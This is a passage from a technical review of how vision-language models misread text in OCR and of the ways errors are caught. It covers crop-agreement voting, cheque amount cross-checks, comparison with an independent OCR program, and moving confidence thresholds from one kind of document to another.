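2. The VLM reads each version with the same instruction and no randomness.
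3. The program ignores differences in spacing and capitals, and discards any reading too long to fit in the crop.
4. At least three readings must remain, and one string must be more common than every other.
5. In the standard setting, that string must account for at least half of the remaining readings. Their average distance from it must be no more than 0.4, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means entirely different.

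If a reading fails any test, the program withholds it. Suppose four versions of the prescription give "60 mg" and one gives "80 mg". The agreement is 80% and the average distance only 0.04, so the program releases "60 mg". A stricter setting that requires 90% agreement would withhold it. But if all five versions give "80 mg", the program releases the wrong dose at any setting.

The researchers tested three VLMs on two standard sets of word images. The program released between 89.0% and 96.2% of the readings and lowered the CER in all six combinations of model and image set. LLaVA-Phi3, which sometimes writes long strings of invented text, improved the most. Its CER on IIIT5K fell from 110.5% to 8.4%. Readings with at least twice as many errors as the true word has characters fell from 33.7 to 0.3 per 1,000.

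Ordinary misreadings mostly got through. Of the released readings, 76.69% were exactly right, compared with 13.22% of the withheld ones. For the 3,000 images, with 89.5% released, this works out as follows:

| | Released | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2,059 | 42 |
| Wrong | 626 | 273 |

The program therefore stopped about 30% of the wrong readings. It withheld few correct ones, but nearly a quarter of what it released was still wrong. It controls runaway text well. But if "VEICHLES" is misread as "VEHICLES", the reading is the right length and may not change when the crop moves by a few pixels, so neither the length test nor the agreement test would be likely to stop it.

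For LLaVA-Phi3, the program did much better than a threshold on token probability at similar coverage, where the threshold left 19.6 severe errors per 1,000. For GLM-OCR, a specialised model that rarely produces runaway text, the difference on the same images was small, with a CER of 4.0% against 4.4%. The five readings took 4.5 times as long as one, while seven took 6.3 times as long and brought no further benefit. Gong and colleagues suggest using the program only for uncertain or important text, but selecting uncertain text by its low confidence score would miss confident errors.

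### Two amounts that should not match

Cheques can show when a model fills in one reading from another. A cheque states the amount in numerals and again in words, and banks treat a difference as a sign of a mistake or fraud. *CARLAR Influence* (Choi, Paul and Singh, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 124 cheques whose two amounts differed. GPT-4.1 still returned matching amounts for 9.7% of them, and Claude for 4.0%.

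The researchers then blacked out the numerals when asking for that amount. The models returned matching amounts on 71.0% and 52.4% of the cheques. The researchers also tried blacking out the words instead, on a larger set of 243 cheques, including some with one amount missing from the labels. The rate of matches changed little. The models apparently inferred the numerals from the words, though a match on a particular cheque doesn't prove this.

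The usual check, a program that compares the two amounts, misses these errors because the readings agree. A confidence threshold can miss them too. On the larger set, GPT-4.1's confidence in the numerals averaged 94.9 out of 100 for the 55 cheques with a false match, compared with 83.7 for all cheques. Claude's averaged 65.2 for false matches and 75.9 overall, so its score gave some warning. Choi and colleagues did not repeat identical requests, so it is unknown whether the same false matches would recur.

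Hiding the words, so that they could not create an expectation about the numerals, worked better. When the models read the numerals from a small crop and the words from the whole cheque, the rate of false matches on the larger set fell from 5.3% to 0.4% for GPT-4.1 and from 5.8% to 1.6% for Claude. Reading the words from a crop and the numerals from the whole cheque raised the rate to about 15%. A bank could therefore read the numerals from both the crop and the whole cheque and withhold the amount if the two readings differ, although nobody has yet tested this as a measure of doubt.

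Karamolegkou and colleagues measured how much the image raised each token's probability on the Greek editions. This test could also reveal words that came from the prior, but it would probably miss many of Qwen3-VL's word substitutions because those did depend on the image.

### A second reader with different expectations

An independent OCR program can expose an error that the VLM repeats confidently. Jin and colleagues' system for financial documents looks for each extracted value among the words that a separate OCR program found on the page, allowing for different date and number formats. No match is a strong sign of an error, and several matches make the value ambiguous.

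This check is suited to catching errors from the language prior. If the page has "prbolem" and the VLM returns "problem", Tesseract will usually have copied the typo, and the two won't match. An invented organisation number would also cause a mismatch. The check misses a wrong value that appears elsewhere on the page, such as last year's total, and a digit that both programs misread the same way.

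The OCR program's confidence is also useful. In *Beyond Logprobs*, OCR confidence in the area around an extracted value was the best predictor of whether the value was correct. It was a better predictor than the language model's token probabilities, which can stay high for garbled text.

Agreement among several readers can give a stronger signal, but fewer images get a result. *VERDICT* (2026) tested it on drawings of chemical structures, which software converts into machine-readable formulas. Accepting a result only when at least three programs agreed cut the error rate by a factor of 1.8 to 11.8 on four collections, while keeping 52.5% to 95.0% of the images. When the programs had to answer every time, voting changed accuracy by between −0.6 and +3.4 points, so nearly all the benefit came from being able to withhold an answer. Like any comparison of readers, this method misses errors that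 the programs share.

### Using a threshold on other documents

A threshold or temperature chosen on one kind of document often fails on another. Ferdous fitted a temperature on clear photographs, where the model's scores were too low, and the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 9.0 points to 0.2. In severe low light, where the scores were already overconfident, the same temperature made them more so and raised the ECE from 65.0 points to 75.6.

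Smaller changes to the temperature do less damage. The best temperature for Tarride and colleagues' handwriting reader was 4.0 on one collection and 3.5 on another. Using 2.0 for both lowered the correlation between confidence and accuracy only slightly, from 0.78 to 0.74 on the first collection and from 0.72 to 0.69 on the second.

Probes do less well on images unlike those they were trained on. The hidden-state probes that Yao and colleagues trained for Qwen on charts, maps and web pages made the right decision 76.3% of the time on similar images but only 53.7% on the other three sets, where withholding every answer would have done better. Probes trained on the broadest set of OCR tasks reached 66.8% on the other sets, slightly ahead of the 63.1% for agreement among sampled answers. In most of the other comparisons, agreement among sampled answers transferred better than the hidden-state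 probes.

Gong and colleagues used the same settings for every model and data set. Coverage stayed fairly stable, but the character error rate (CER) of the released text ranged from 2.3% to 9.3%. An office that copied their settings would still have to measure the error rate on its own documents.

Even documents from the same district can differ. Munim and colleagues' threshold of 0.99 sent between 16.7% and 87.6% of a village's index pages to the quick check. They also tried setting the threshold more cautiously to allow for chance variation in the validation pages. On new villages, this method met the 99% target overall but passed only 54.5% of pages, while the simpler method passed 70.2% but missed the target. No rule they tried met the target in every village while still passing a useful share of pages.

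*Beyond Logprobs* suggests that about 165 labelled samples are enough to recalibrate its scores for a new kind of document. That many may correct the general level of the scores, but confirming an error rate below 0.5% takes roughly 600.
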